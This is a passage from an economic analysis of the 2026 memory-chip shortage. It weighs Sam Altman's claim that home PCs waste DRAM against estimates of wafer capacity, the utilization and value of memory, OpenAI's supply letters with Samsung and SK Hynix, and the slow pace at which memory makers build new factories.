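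HBM's speed more than makes up for its lower capacity per wafer when the memory is busy. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as PC memory, so an H200's 141 gigabytes use as much as 423 gigabytes of PC memory. When the H200 runs Llama 3.1 70B for 32 people with short conversations, its limit is about 1,270 tokens a second, or 3 for each of those 423 gigabytes. The PC with two DDR5 sticks generates 2.4 tokens a second from 37.7 gigabytes, or 0.06 per gigabyte. The H200 therefore produces nearly 50 times as much text from the same wafer capacity. Its advantage over an M4 Max, which has much faster memory than the PC, is about eightfold. With 131,072-token conversations, the H200 has room for only two users, and its advantage shrinks to about 13-fold over the PC and twofold over the M4 Max.

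Memory makers don't always gain by switching to HBM, however. TrendForce calculated that since the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of 64-gigabyte server modules has brought in more money than a wafer of HBM. HBM takes three times the wafer capacity per gigabyte, but at the prices Sean reports it costs $1.67 per gigabit, or about $13 a gigabyte, hardly more than the $12 that PC owners were paying in shops. Tom's Hardware says HBM sells for five times as much per bit, which doesn't fit these prices but may describe the market before ordinary memory became so expensive. TrendForce expects HBM to rise to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. Until then, ordinary server memory competes with PCs for chips at least as strongly as HBM does.

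### How much smaller PCs would free

Altman did not estimate how much memory home computers take from data centers. A rough estimate requires the number of new PCs, the memory in each, and the world's DRAM output.

The research company IDC forecasts that 255 million PCs will ship in 2026, according to 新浪科技's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026). If these PCs average 16 gigabytes of memory, a figure between the 8 in cheap laptops and the 32 in gaming PCs, they will contain 255 million × 16, or about 4.1 billion gigabytes (4.1 exabytes).

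World DRAM output can be estimated from the HBM market, which Micron valued at about $35 billion in 2025. If the price was already $1.67 per gigabit, buyers got 21 billion gigabits, or 2.6 exabytes. TrendForce put HBM at about 8% of DRAM bits at the end of that year, so total output was about 33 exabytes. Micron expected industry shipments to grow by around 20% in 2026, to roughly 40 exabytes.

TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) supports a figure of that size. It reports a projection by Taiwan's Commercial Times that cloud companies would use 3 exabytes of high-speed memory in 2026, equivalent to nearly 20% of the world's DRAM supply once the extra wafers this memory needs are counted. If high-speed memory takes three times as many wafers as ordinary memory, 3 exabytes of it use the wafers for 9 exabytes of ordinary memory, or 23% of a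 world supply of 40 exabytes. The projection includes some graphics memory, which takes fewer wafers than HBM, so the true share should be a little lower.

New PCs therefore account for about a tenth of the world's DRAM. The share would be 8% if they averaged 12 gigabytes and 15% if they averaged 24. Memory on graphics cards and modules that people buy separately would raise the share.

The table shows what data centers would gain from several changes if memory makers gave them all the freed capacity. The last two columns assume that all of this capacity goes to HBM, that three exabytes of freed memory yield one exabyte of HBM, and that HBM supply is 3.6 exabytes (9% of 40 exabytes).

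| Change in 2026 | PC memory freed (exabytes) | Share of world DRAM | HBM gained (exabytes) | Increase in HBM supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 buyer in 100 does without 64 GB for AI | 0.16 | 0.4% | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| New PCs average 12 GB instead of 16 | 1.0 | 2.6% | 0.34 | 9% |
| New PCs average 8 GB | 2.0 | 5% | 0.68 | 19% |
| Nobody buys a PC | 4.1 | 10% | 1.4 | 38% |

Cutting the memory in every new PC from 16 gigabytes to 12 would free enough manufacturing capacity to make HBM for about 1.2 million AI chips with 288 gigabytes each. That HBM would be enough for nearly 90 million short conversations at once with Llama 3.1 70B, run in batches of 32. If the capacity went to ordinary server memory instead, data centers would gain 0.8 to 1 exabyte, depending on how much of it the makers use for error correction.

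These amounts are useful but small compared with the growth already under way. Memory output was due to grow by 20% in 2026, or more than 6 exabytes, which is more than all the memory in that year's new PCs. The cut to 12 gigabytes would free about as much memory as two months of that growth. This estimate includes cuts to both business and home PCs, since IDC counts both. If households buy half of all PCs, cutting the memory in home PCs alone would free half as much.

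The first row fits the narrow reading of Altman's remark. Its figure of one buyer in a hundred is a guess, but even if one in twenty bought an extra 64 gigabytes, the total would be 0.8 exabytes, or 2% of world output. Altman's advice could make sense for an individual buyer without easing the shortage much.

Wafers freed from PC memory might not become HBM quickly, because the factories need more stacking equipment. Sean describes both wafers and stacking lines as bottlenecks.

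### The shift in 2026

High prices are already leading PC buyers to give up memory. IDC forecasts 255 million PCs, which is 13.9%, or about 41 million, fewer than in 2025. At 16 gigabytes each, those 41 million PCs would have contained 0.66 exabytes of memory. The wafer capacity needed to make that much PC memory could produce 0.22 exabytes of HBM.

PC sales got worse as the year went on. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that third-quarter shipments fell 20.1% from a year earlier, to 62.7 million. IDC blamed supply constraints and prices driven up by AI data centers, but also heavy stockpiling earlier in the year, so the quarterly figure exaggerates the lasting loss. Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026) reports that IDC expects shipments to fall another 11.2% in 2027. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) attributes the slump to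 AI's demand for memory.

In *Forecast*, a summary of research by the firm Gartner, Pant (2026) predicted a "massive reallocation of wafers toward AI server memory" that would reduce demand for gigabytes of memory in phones and PCs by 7%. Gartner expected servers to take 38% of all DRAM bits in 2026, nearly four times the PC share estimated above.

People who upgrade their own computers may lose more than those who buy new ones. They usually buy memory from module makers, which purchase DRAM chips and assemble them into sticks. The head of Apacer, a Taiwanese module maker, warned that the supply of chips to these companies could drop by more than 70% in 2027 (Uko, 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). Apacer had reason to emphasize the danger because it was raising money to buy inventory, but it had also acted on its forecast by stockpiling $383 million of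 memory.

### When home AI takes nothing from data centers

Altman's critics have a good technical reply, because installed memory is so hard to move. People who run a model in memory they already own, like the gamer with 32 gigabytes, take no chips from a data center and may reduce its workload.

Microsoft says more than 1.4 billion devices run Windows. If they average only 8 gigabytes of memory each, they contain about 11 exabytes, which is more than a quarter of the world's annual memory output. Almost none of that memory will ever reach a data center.

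A data center saves a small amount of memory when one person stops using a shared model, because it frees only that person's cache. For a short conversation, the cache takes up 2.7 gigabytes with Llama 3.1 70B and less than 0.06 gigabytes with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The operator can unload a whole copy of the model only after many people have stopped using it.

The reply fails when someone buys memory for AI. Suppose a person adds 64 gigabytes to run Llama 3.1 70B at home. In a data center that processes requests in batches of 32, the same person needs 3.8 gigabytes while active. If a fifth of users are active at the busiest time, each accounts for 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76 gigabytes of HBM, which takes as much wafer capacity as 2.3 gigabytes of PC memory. The home memory therefore takes 28 times as much wafer capacity as the data center memory it replaces. Even for a user who was always active, it would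 replace the equivalent of only 11 gigabytes of PC memory.

When someone is replacing an old PC anyway, only the memory they add for AI counts as new demand.

Resale also weakens the reply. An owner with two spare 16-gigabyte sticks can't send them to OpenAI, but can sell them to someone building a PC, who then doesn't need new ones. The wafer capacity that would have gone into those 32 gigabytes is then available for other buyers, including data centers. Keeping the sticks to run a model therefore leaves less memory for others, if the owner would otherwise have sold them. Soldered memory can be resold only with the whole laptop.

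The reply is also less convincing in the long run, because manufacturers respond to how people use their devices. Micron said in December 2025 that AI was increasing the amount of memory in phones, and that the share of flagship models shipping with 12 gigabytes had more than doubled in a year, to 59%. If local AI becomes a standard feature, buyers will pay for the extra memory whether or not they use it, and the "memory people already own" will come to include memory that was added for AI.

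### Sending the work to idle PCs

Another way to use the idle memory in home PCs is to leave it there and send the PCs work. Volunteer computing projects have done this since the 1990s. SETI@home used people's idle PCs to search radio recordings for signals from other civilizations, and Folding@home simulates how proteins move. In spring 2020, Folding@home's volunteers together provided more computing power than the fastest supercomputer of the time.

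Those projects could cut their work into pieces that a PC could process for hours without contacting any other machine. Language models that fit on one PC can work in much the same way, but a larger model has to be spread across several PCs, which must communicate for every token. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020) identified communication between machines as the main problem for training models on volunteers' computers. Home internet connections are much slower than the links inside a data center, and the usual training methods constantly transfer large amounts of intermediate data.

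Petals, an open-source system, does inference this way. Each volunteer's computer holds a few consecutive layers of the model. The user's computer sends a list of numbers representing the latest token to the first machine, which runs its layers and passes the result to the next. The last machine returns the output needed to choose the next token. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) describes how the system recovers when a volunteer disconnects mid-answer. Petals generated text up to ten times as fast as a single machine that had to keep loading parts of the model from slower memory.

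Running a large model on computers spread across the internet was still slow. In *Petals* (2022), Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 machines across Europe and North America and got about 0.8 tokens a second. The project later reported up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 70B. In a test with three powerful servers, network delay affected speed more than bandwidth did. Reducing the connection from 1,000 megabits a second to 100 hardly changed the speed of about 1.7 tokens a second, but adding a delay of 100 milliseconds lowered it to about 1.2.

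A chain of home PCs would have the same delays. Suppose ten PCs each hold a tenth of Llama 3.1 70B, and a message takes 30 milliseconds to travel from one to the next. Reading the weights takes 0.39 seconds per token in total, as it would on one PC. The ten messages add 0.3 seconds. Each message contains 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, and uploading ten of them at 20 megabits a second adds another 0.07 seconds. The chain produces about 1.3 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes over six minutes.

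Upload speed matters more when the user submits a long text, because the machines have to pass data for every token along the chain. For 8,192 tokens this is 134 megabytes, which takes 54 seconds to upload at each step. The machines can overlap their transfers by passing the text on in sections, so the whole chain might need little more than a minute. A book of 131,072 tokens would take at least 14 minutes.

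Data centers usually split large models differently, and home connections are too slow for their method. Several chips share the work of each layer and combine their results before starting the next. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) argues that at large scale, network delays limit inference more than memory speed does, even inside a data center. Its calculations use four communication steps per layer at one microsecond each, or about a third of a millisecond per token for an 80-layer model. At 30 milliseconds per step, communication would take nearly ten seconds per token.

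Chains of home PCs are more useful when nobody is waiting for the answer. While one machine works on the first user's token, another can work on the second user's, so a chain of ten PCs can serve ten people at once without slowing down much. Each machine can also batch several requests. Such a chain could summarize a large public archive overnight, using memory that would otherwise go unused.

Putting a complete copy on each PC is simpler for small models. A coordinator could send separate questions to thousands of computers running gpt-oss-20b. A 500-token answer is about two kilobytes of text, so even a poor connection would be enough. The volunteers would pay for the electricity and could need their memory back at any moment.

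Neither arrangement keeps the user's data at home. The Petals researchers acknowledge that other people's machines process what a user sends, so the user loses the privacy that attracts many people to local AI. A volunteer's computer could also return a wrong answer, by accident or on purpose. Volunteer projects have often checked for this by giving the same task to two machines and comparing the results, but that doubles the work. Two language models can also give different answers to the same question without either being faulty.

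## Whether higher utilization means better use

In October, Altman argued that home PCs are a bad use of the world's memory supply because their memory is busy less of the time than memory in a data center. That conclusion follows only if an hour of use is worth about the same in both places. *Sam Altman Says PC Owners Should Have Plenty of RAM* (Kicevski, 2026) reported that by November he no longer treated lower utilization as enough to show that memory was badly used.

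Inferring better use from higher utilization is reasonable when the job is the same in both places. A recipe from a language model is worth about as much to the cook whether it comes from a laptop or a server, so it makes sense to prefer the place that needs less memory. Altman was making this kind of comparison on the narrow reading of his remark. The broad reading compares different jobs, such as a stranger's chatbot answers and someone's tax return or evening game, and we can't tell which of those matters more from how many hours the memory is in use.

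### Valuable things that sit idle

Economists call an allocation efficient when each unit of a resource goes to whoever values it most. They usually measure value by willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up to have the thing. Hours of use affect the answer only as one of two factors:

value = hours of use × value per hour of use.

If a data center uses a gigabyte of memory half the time and a home PC uses one 5% of the time, an hour of use at home has to be worth ten times as much for the two to produce equal value. The value of an hour in the data center includes its value to everyone the gigabyte helps serve in that hour, which can be many people when requests are batched.

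Something can be worth having even if it is rarely used, provided each use is valuable enough. A household might use a kitchen fire extinguisher for one minute in ten years, or 0.00002% of the time. Suppose there is a 1-in-200 chance that it stops a fire in those years that would have done $20,000 of damage. The extinguisher is then worth $100 to the household, even leaving aside the danger to life, and costs perhaps $30. If fifty households shared one extinguisher, its utilization would rise fiftyfold, but it would be nearly worthless because the kitchen would burn while somebody ran down the street to fetch it.

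The same fifty households do share a fire engine, because it costs too much for one family and is still useful if it arrives ten minutes late. Chatbot answers are more like the fire engine, since they reach most users within seconds from a data center hundreds of miles away. The memory that holds an open video project is more like the extinguisher, because it has to be in the machine doing the editing.

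The best place for memory also depends on how much good an additional gigabyte would do there, rather than on the average value of a gigabyte. The first 8 gigabytes make a PC usable, while going from 64 to 96 makes no difference to most owners. So someone could believe that PCs matter more to the world than chatbots do and still think that the last memory stick in a well-equipped desktop would do more good in a server.

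### Capacity that is ready when needed

Someone who edits video for eight hours every Saturday uses the extra memory for a little under 5% of the week. Nearly all of its value comes in those eight hours, when it determines whether the project plays smoothly or keeps stalling while the PC accesses its drive. The editor gets no use from the memory from Sunday to Friday, but can't trade those idle hours for more memory on Saturday.

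Electricity companies face the same problem and pay heavily for equipment that rarely runs. Some gas-fired power plants operate for only a few hundred hours a year, when demand is highest. A plant that runs for 438 hours is in use 5% of the year. A 2013 study by the consultancy London Economics, for the British government and energy regulator, estimated that a power cut at a winter peak cost homes and small businesses about £17,000 for each megawatt-hour they went without. That was more than a hundred times what households normally paid for the same electricity.

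Having something available can be valuable even if it is never used. In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod pointed out that people may be willing to pay to keep a hospital or a national park open even if they never visit it. A PC buyer who takes 32 gigabytes when 16 would do for now is paying partly for the same assurance. It is worth more in a shortage, since memory may become more expensive or go out of stock. But each buyer who takes extra to be safe leaves less for others, which makes the shortage worse. The computer industry's stockpiling in early 2026 followed the same logic.

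How much people lose by going without something depends on their fallback. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Altman recalled a time when Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, went down. Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. Altman answered "not all the way", but said the outage had made him wonder what would happen if people couldn't. OpenAI's programmers could still write code by hand, only more slowly. A person who runs AI at home usually has a better fallback, because a chatbot in a data center often gives stronger answers than the home model, though it doesn't offer the same privacy. A gamer can stream games instead. A video editor can work slowly, or rent a remote machine and upload the footage.

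AI operators also pay to keep spare capacity ready. The permanent reserve that Lin and colleagues described protects many customers at once, so it is more economical than fifty separate reserves in fifty homes. But it is still deliberately idle, and an operator who thinks that is sensible can't object to home memory merely because it is idle.

### Two buyers of 16 gigabytes

Suppose a data center would pay $12 a gigabyte for memory after covering its other costs, about what PC owners paid in shops in August. It would then bid $192 for 16 gigabytes. If the memory lasts four years and a PC owner uses it 5% of the time, the owner gets about 1,750 hours of use. The memory is worth more to the owner than the data center's bid if each of those hours is worth more than $192 ÷ 1,750, or about 11 cents.

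The first buyer is a video editor who saves five minutes of waiting in every hour of work, or about 146 hours over four years. If the editor's time is worth $10 an hour, the memory is worth $1,460 to the editor, and moving it to the data center would raise its utilization but destroy nearly $1,270 of value.

The second buyer wants the memory to run a model at home but could use a free chatbot instead. This buyer enjoys tinkering and likes the privacy, but would pay only 5 cents an hour for those benefits. The memory is worth about $90 at home, so the data center should have it.

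Both buyers use the memory for exactly 5% of the time. Two variations show that neither the type of work nor the hours can settle the matter alone:

| Buyer | Share of time in use | Value per hour of use | Value over four years | Higher than the $192 bid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video editor | 5% | 83 cents | $1,460 | yes |
| AI hobbyist | 5% | 5 cents | $90 | no |
| Therapist who runs AI on confidential notes | 5% | $1 | $1,750 | yes |
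| Video editor, 50 minutes a week | 0.5% | 83 cents | $150 | no |

The last row supports Altman's argument. For a given person and a given job, less use means less value, and below some level of use the memory would do more good elsewhere. But that level differs from buyer to buyer. It is about 0.5% of the time for a buyer to whom an hour of use is worth $1, and about 11% for one to whom it is worth 5 cents.

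### Allocation by price

A defender of the data centers can reply that nobody needs to work out what memory is worth to other people, because the market price already reflects it. Friedrich Hayek made the general argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), using tin as an example. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economize, even if few of them know why. Each user knows what tin is worth in their own work, and no central office could collect all that knowledge.

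The argument is strong when applied to memory. The editor pays the higher price and the hobbyist doesn't buy. Data centers have been outbidding PC buyers throughout 2026, and PC sales have fallen. On this view, many of the people who decided against buying a PC valued the memory less than data centers did, so the chips went to the better use without anybody having to measure how busy they were.

But this reply is a better defense of the data centers than of Altman's remark. Kicevski reported that at Semafor's event Altman guessed DRAM prices had risen fivefold or sevenfold, though he said he didn't know the exact figure. A person who buys 64 gigabytes at several times the old price has outbid the data centers for that memory. If prices are a good guide to value, that purchase is as efficient as any of OpenAI's, even if the buyer rarely turns the computer on.

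People who bought their memory before prices rose haven't shown that they would pay the current price. By keeping it, they give up the resale price, which suggests that they value it at least that much. This is weaker evidence than a purchase, since selling used memory takes some effort and people tend to ask more for things they own than they would pay for them.

### Wealth, investors and very large buyers

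Willingness to pay also depends on how much money the buyer has. A student with $150 to spare can't match a $192 bid, even if the memory would make the difference between finishing an engineering course and dropping it. In 1977, the economist Martin Weitzman compared selling a good at a market price with giving everyone an equal ration. He found that prices are better at getting the good to those who need it most when needs vary widely, and that rations are better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal.

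Memory is hard to judge under Weitzman's rule. Needs range from 8 gigabytes for browsing to 96 for large video projects, so an equal ration would give many people memory they have no use for, which favors selling it at market prices. But a household can bid far less than a company that raises billions, which favors rationing. The inequality doesn't benefit only the rich, though, because companies buy data center memory to serve their users, including students who can't afford 64 gigabytes but can use ChatGPT for free.

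OpenAI's planned infrastructure spending through 2030 is more than 35 times its 2025 annualized revenue. Investors pay for much of this spending, so OpenAI's bids for memory depend mainly on what it and its backers expect people to pay in the future. Those expectations may be right. If they are wrong, memory makers will have sent chips to half-empty data centers while PC buyers went without, and high prices will have made this look efficient at the time. At the Semafor event, when AI stocks were falling, Altman pointed to a related weakness: many hardware suppliers are planning around the same few buyers (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI*). Hayek relied on the knowledge of millions of separate users, which counts for less when a few companies' forecasts set so much of the demand.

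A very large buyer can also raise the price. Contrary Research describes reports from October 2025 that OpenAI alone planned to take up to 40% of the world's DRAM, or 900,000 wafers a month, through two deals signed simultaneously with Samsung and SK Hynix. If supply is fixed and each 1% rise in price makes other customers buy about 0.5% less, the price has to rise by 23% to free a tenth of the supply for a newcomer. It has to nearly triple to free 40%.

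OpenAI can't have taken that much in 2026, because Gartner forecast that all the world's servers together would take 38%. The deals didn't start the price rises either. According to Contrary Research, Micron had already raised its prices by 30% in September, before news of the deals.

A higher price doesn't prove that memory is misallocated, since the large buyer normally pays it too and the customers who value the memory least drop out first. The timing of the two deals is a better reason to complain. A supplier can charge more if it knows that its competitor has just promised a large part of its output to the same buyer. By signing with both suppliers at once, the buyer may get a price that doesn't yet reflect its own demand, while later customers pay the higher one. In that case, the buyer hasn't had to show that it values the memory more than they do.

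The same deals are an example of paying for readiness. They covered unfinished wafers rather than finished modules, so OpenAI could decide later whether to make them into HBM or another kind of memory. A PC owner who buys more memory than today's programs need does so for a similar reason, on a much smaller scale.

### Spreadsheets, browsing and games

Andrew Freedman observed in Tom's Hardware that Altman's argument assumes AI work is worth more than the spreadsheets, web browsing and games people use home PCs for. Only the broad reading depends on this assumption, because the narrow reading compares AI with AI. Altman gave no evidence for the assumption in the sentences about memory.

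Elsewhere in the Cheeky Pint interview, Altman illustrated what AI is good for by describing children of eight or ten who make complete 3D video games in minutes, with ideas that no adult would have had. That is a real benefit of memory in data centers, but people need computers at home to play those games. AI also writes spreadsheets and web pages, so part of its value depends on people having machines that can open them. Altman also admitted that his field had not done a great job of explaining why "all of the potential downside of this technology is worth it".

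Economists have estimated the value of digital services by asking people how much money they would want in return for giving them up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) found that the median American would want about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, $8,400 for email and $1,170 for online video. In 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that American users of generative AI would want an average of $98 to give it up for a month, or nearly $1,200 a year. They put the total benefit for 2024 at $97 billion, while OpenAI's annualized revenue that year was about $6 billion worldwide. People evidently get far more from AI than they pay for it, so a data center operator's bid for memory could understate the memory's value to users. But the same is true of browsing, and by these figures people value ordinary search and email more than AI.

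Such surveys can't settle Freedman's point because they value whole services, such as email, which nobody has to give up to free 16 gigabytes of memory. A better test would offer a random group of PC buyers different amounts of money to accept 16 gigabytes instead of 32, to find the least they would take. An AI company could also vary its usage limits at random and measure how much customers would pay to have the capacity back. The broad reading would look much stronger if most PC buyers accepted $50 while AI users would pay $200 for what the same chips provide, but it would fail if PC buyers demanded $300. The 2026 market offers only hints. For example, many Steam players still had 32 gigabytes after prices rose, but they may have bought the memory earlier.

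The comparison would still leave out effects on other people, on both sides. A drug that researchers find with AI helps patients who never paid for the computing, and AI-written scam emails harm the people they deceive. Even so, the great successes of AI are a poor guide to what one more gigabyte would achieve. A company that runs short of memory can protect its most valuable work and cut back elsewhere, for instance by tightening the limits on free accounts. A gamer's second 16 gigabytes should therefore probably be compared with a few more free chatbot messages a day.

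## Whether more memory production would end the conflict

By November 2026, Altman and his critics both wanted manufacturers to make more memory. Enough of it would remove the first premise of Altman's argument, that supply is limited. Companies are building new factories, but most will produce little before 2027 or 2028, and AI companies may buy much of the factories' output.

### How the shortage arose

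The shortage resulted from an earlier glut. Sales of PCs and phones fell in 2022 after the pandemic boom, memory prices collapsed, and memory makers cut production and investment. SK Hynix more than halved its capital spending in 2023. Samsung suspended work on P5, a new factory at Pyeongtaek in South Korea, and resumed it only in November 2025. Contrary Research says new US rules requiring Samsung and SK Hynix to obtain licenses for American equipment made the slowdown worse.

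Demand recovered before capacity did. In early September 2025, as the big cloud and AI companies were settling their data-center budgets for 2026, the storage maker Sandisk raised its prices by 10%. Micron followed with a 30% increase within two weeks.

The price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit in American shops roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. The increase was larger in Poland. Spider's Web's *Gość od ChataGPT zabrałby RAM z twojego komputera. Teraz jeszcze tupie nóżką* (2026) gives a price of 2,500 to 3,000 złoty for such a kit in November 2026, up from less than 400. It dates the lower price to the end of 2025, which is probably a few months too late, since prices were already climbing by then. Either way, the price rose at least sixfold, in line with Altman's own guess for DRAM in general.

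In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory brand. People who build or upgrade their own PCs lost a major supplier, but Micron still sells memory to PC makers. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* (2026) therefore overstated the change when it reported that Micron was redirecting all its wafers to business and data-center customers.

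### What OpenAI agreed to in Seoul

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI announced letters of intent, which are usually not binding, with Samsung and SK Hynix. OpenAI (2025) said the two makers planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month" (a wafer start is a blank wafer entering production).

The memory makers were even vaguer. SK Group (2025), the conglomerate that includes SK Hynix, described demand for "up to" 900,000 wafers and left the actual volumes to later talks. Samsung wrote that OpenAI's demand was "projected to reach up to" that number and that Samsung would help meet it.

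The widely cited 40% figure comes from dividing this target, 900,000 wafers a month, by the world's forecast capacity for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* used a forecast of about 2.25 million wafers a month. But the target was for a later date. If capacity kept growing at the 8.7% a year that analysts predicted for 2025, 900,000 wafers a month would be 29% of the world total by 2029.

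Early estimates of the letters' value also suggest that OpenAI would buy fewer than 900,000 wafers a month. IEEE ComSoc, the communications society of the engineers' association IEEE, valued the letters at more than 100 trillion won, or $71.3 billion, over four years. According to SK Group, 900,000 wafers a month was more than double the industry's HBM capacity at the time. Buyers spent about $35 billion on HBM in 2025, so that many wafers of HBM would have cost more than $70 billion a year. So $71.3 billion spread over four years would pay for about a quarter of the target, or roughly 10% of the world's 2025 capacity. It would pay for more if OpenAI took unfinished wafers at a lower price.

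The Deep Dive points out that neither letter created an enforceable obligation to buy or deliver any chips. There is no public count of how much memory OpenAI has received since, and one would be hard to make because OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity and the HBM it uses usually arrives already attached to chips from Nvidia or another company.

In September 2026 OpenAI and Samsung extended their relationship to custom AI chips and next-generation memory, as Shaik (2026) reported in *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI*. On 31 October, two days after the Cheeky Pint episode came out, Altman met executives of Samsung and SK, according to Wang (2026) in *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens*. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* found no new memory deal from the trip. By then, Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027, and SK Hynix had effectively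 committed its DRAM and HBM output through 2029.

### Whether OpenAI caused the scarcity

White summarized the critics' objection that OpenAI may buy up 40% of the world's DRAM while Altman treats the 32 gigabytes in someone's computer as greed. Many people went further and blamed OpenAI for the shortage.

OpenAI's actual consumption can't have been anywhere near 40% of the world's DRAM capacity. By Friar's figures, it added about 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025. If each AI chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 650,000 chips. At 288 gigabytes of HBM per chip, they hold about 0.19 exabytes, or 7% of that year's HBM output. If each chip also comes with 240 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and a gigabyte of HBM takes three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of ordinary memory, OpenAI's new chips used about 2% of the world's DRAM capacity.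 To use 40% in 2026, OpenAI would have had to add about 34 gigawatts that year, 18 times its total capacity in 2025.

This estimate leaves out the ordinary servers that OpenAI also needs, but doubling it would not change the conclusion. Other buyers are as large or larger. TechRadar reported that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment in one quarter of 2026, about three-quarters of it on equipment such as GPUs and CPUs. In July, *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (Gulf News, 2026) reported supply agreements worth $950 billion between the two Korean makers and the American chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. That is 13 times the early estimate for OpenAI's letters, though the two sums overlap somewhat because OpenAI uses Nvidia's chips and is designing its own with Broadcom.

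A critic could reply that the announcement itself pushed up prices, however much memory OpenAI went on to buy. A PC maker who reads that one customer may take 40% of the world's memory has good reason to order early, and a memory maker has good reason to charge more. The announcement must have had some effect, but its size is hard to estimate because prices were already rising and other things that happened that autumn also affected them.

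Events in March 2026 offer a rough test of whether fear of OpenAI's orders was the main thing holding memory prices up. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its partner Oracle had dropped a plan to expand their data center in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 gigawatts to 2. Oracle called media reports about the site false. Kotaku (2026) described how people on social media then rediscovered that the Seoul agreements were only letters of intent, while share price losses for the month reached 14% at SK Hynix and about 20% at Samsung and Micron. If fear of OpenAI's orders had been the main cause, memory should have become cheaper over the following months. Some DDR5 prices did dip, but the shortage continued, and DRAM revenue rose by more than half in the second quarter.

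Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, confirmed on 27 March that Microsoft would have a data center there next to OpenAI's. Kotaku concluded that if OpenAI failed altogether, richer companies would take over its buildings, chips and orders.

So the charge is fair against the AI industry as a whole but much weaker against OpenAI alone, because PC memory would probably still have been scarce in 2026 if OpenAI had never signed the letters. Still, home users did not cause prices to triple, and Altman was poorly placed to complain about their 32 gigabytes when his own company had helped cause the increase.

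### Why makers build slowly

Micron announced a new factory in Boise, Idaho, in September 2022. In December 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027, nearly five years after the announcement. SK Hynix chose a site at Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2019 and began building its first factory there in 2025. A maker needs land, permits, power and water before it can install the machines, and then has to tune hundreds of manufacturing steps until enough of the chips work. Manufacturing is also becoming more complex, which Wang (2026) names in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* as one reason why higher spending has not produced more memory quickly.

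A memory maker therefore has to guess prices several years ahead, as do its rivals. When prices are high, they all build factories, and when those factories open together, the price collapses. On Cheeky Pint, Altman illustrated the danger with the example of a $20 billion investment that brings back $19 billion.

The makers have had worse years than that. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year on sales of $15.5 billion, and Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won (about $11 billion) in 2023. SK Hynix is the best guide to the whole cycle because it makes little besides memory:

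| Year | SK Hynix operating profit (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 20.8 |
| 2019 | 2.7 |
| 2020 | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 12.4 |
| 2022 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | −7.7 |
| 2024 | 23.5 |
| 2025 | 47.2 |

SK Hynix made about 19 trillion won in total from 2019 to 2023, despite two slumps. Altman's example fairly describes a factory that opens at the wrong moment, but not the business over a decade.

It fits 2026 even less well. *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* (Amir, 2026) reported in August that Samsung's profits were still rising. Altman predicted on the podcast that the memory makers would each make "like $100 billion of free cash flow in a year". That is plausible, since 40 exabytes of DRAM at $12 a gigabyte would bring in $480 billion, and the makers also sell flash memory. A company with $100 billion a year to spare could cover the price of a $20 billion factory in about ten weeks,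 so it could absorb the loss if building one proved a mistake.

Besides the fear of losses, a large maker has another reason to expand slowly, because extra supply lowers the price of the memory it already sells. If each 1% rise in price makes customers buy about 0.5% less, then 10% more memory on the market lowers the price by 17% and the makers' combined revenue by 9%. Samsung had 39.4% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, by TrendForce's count. If it supplied all the extra memory, its revenue would rise by only about 4%, before the cost of the factory. A maker with 5% of the market that supplied the same amount would multiply its revenue by two and a half.

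This gives small makers a much stronger reason to expand than large ones. The most important small maker is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company with roughly 5% of the market. In December 2025 it applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan, about $4.2 billion, by selling shares in Shanghai. US export controls keep it from buying the most advanced equipment, and it is behind in HBM. That may not matter much to PC owners, who need ordinary DRAM.

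### When supply will ease

Most of the new factories are due in 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix planned to start production at its M15X factory in Cheongju, South Korea, in early 2026 and to open its first Yongin factory in 2027. TrendForce relayed Korean press reports linking M15X to OpenAI's orders. Samsung expects its P5 factory to begin operating in 2028. Micron planned to have a second Idaho factory by the end of 2028, but its New York State site will not supply memory until 2030 or later. Each factory will need a year or more to reach full output.

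Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by about three years:

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | July | 2027 will be the worst year, and the shortage will last until about 2030 |
| Samsung | July | worse in 2027 than in 2026, and lasting through 2028 |
| Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy | September | the gap narrows significantly in 2027, with a possible downturn in 2029 |
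| TrendForce | November | prices stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028 |

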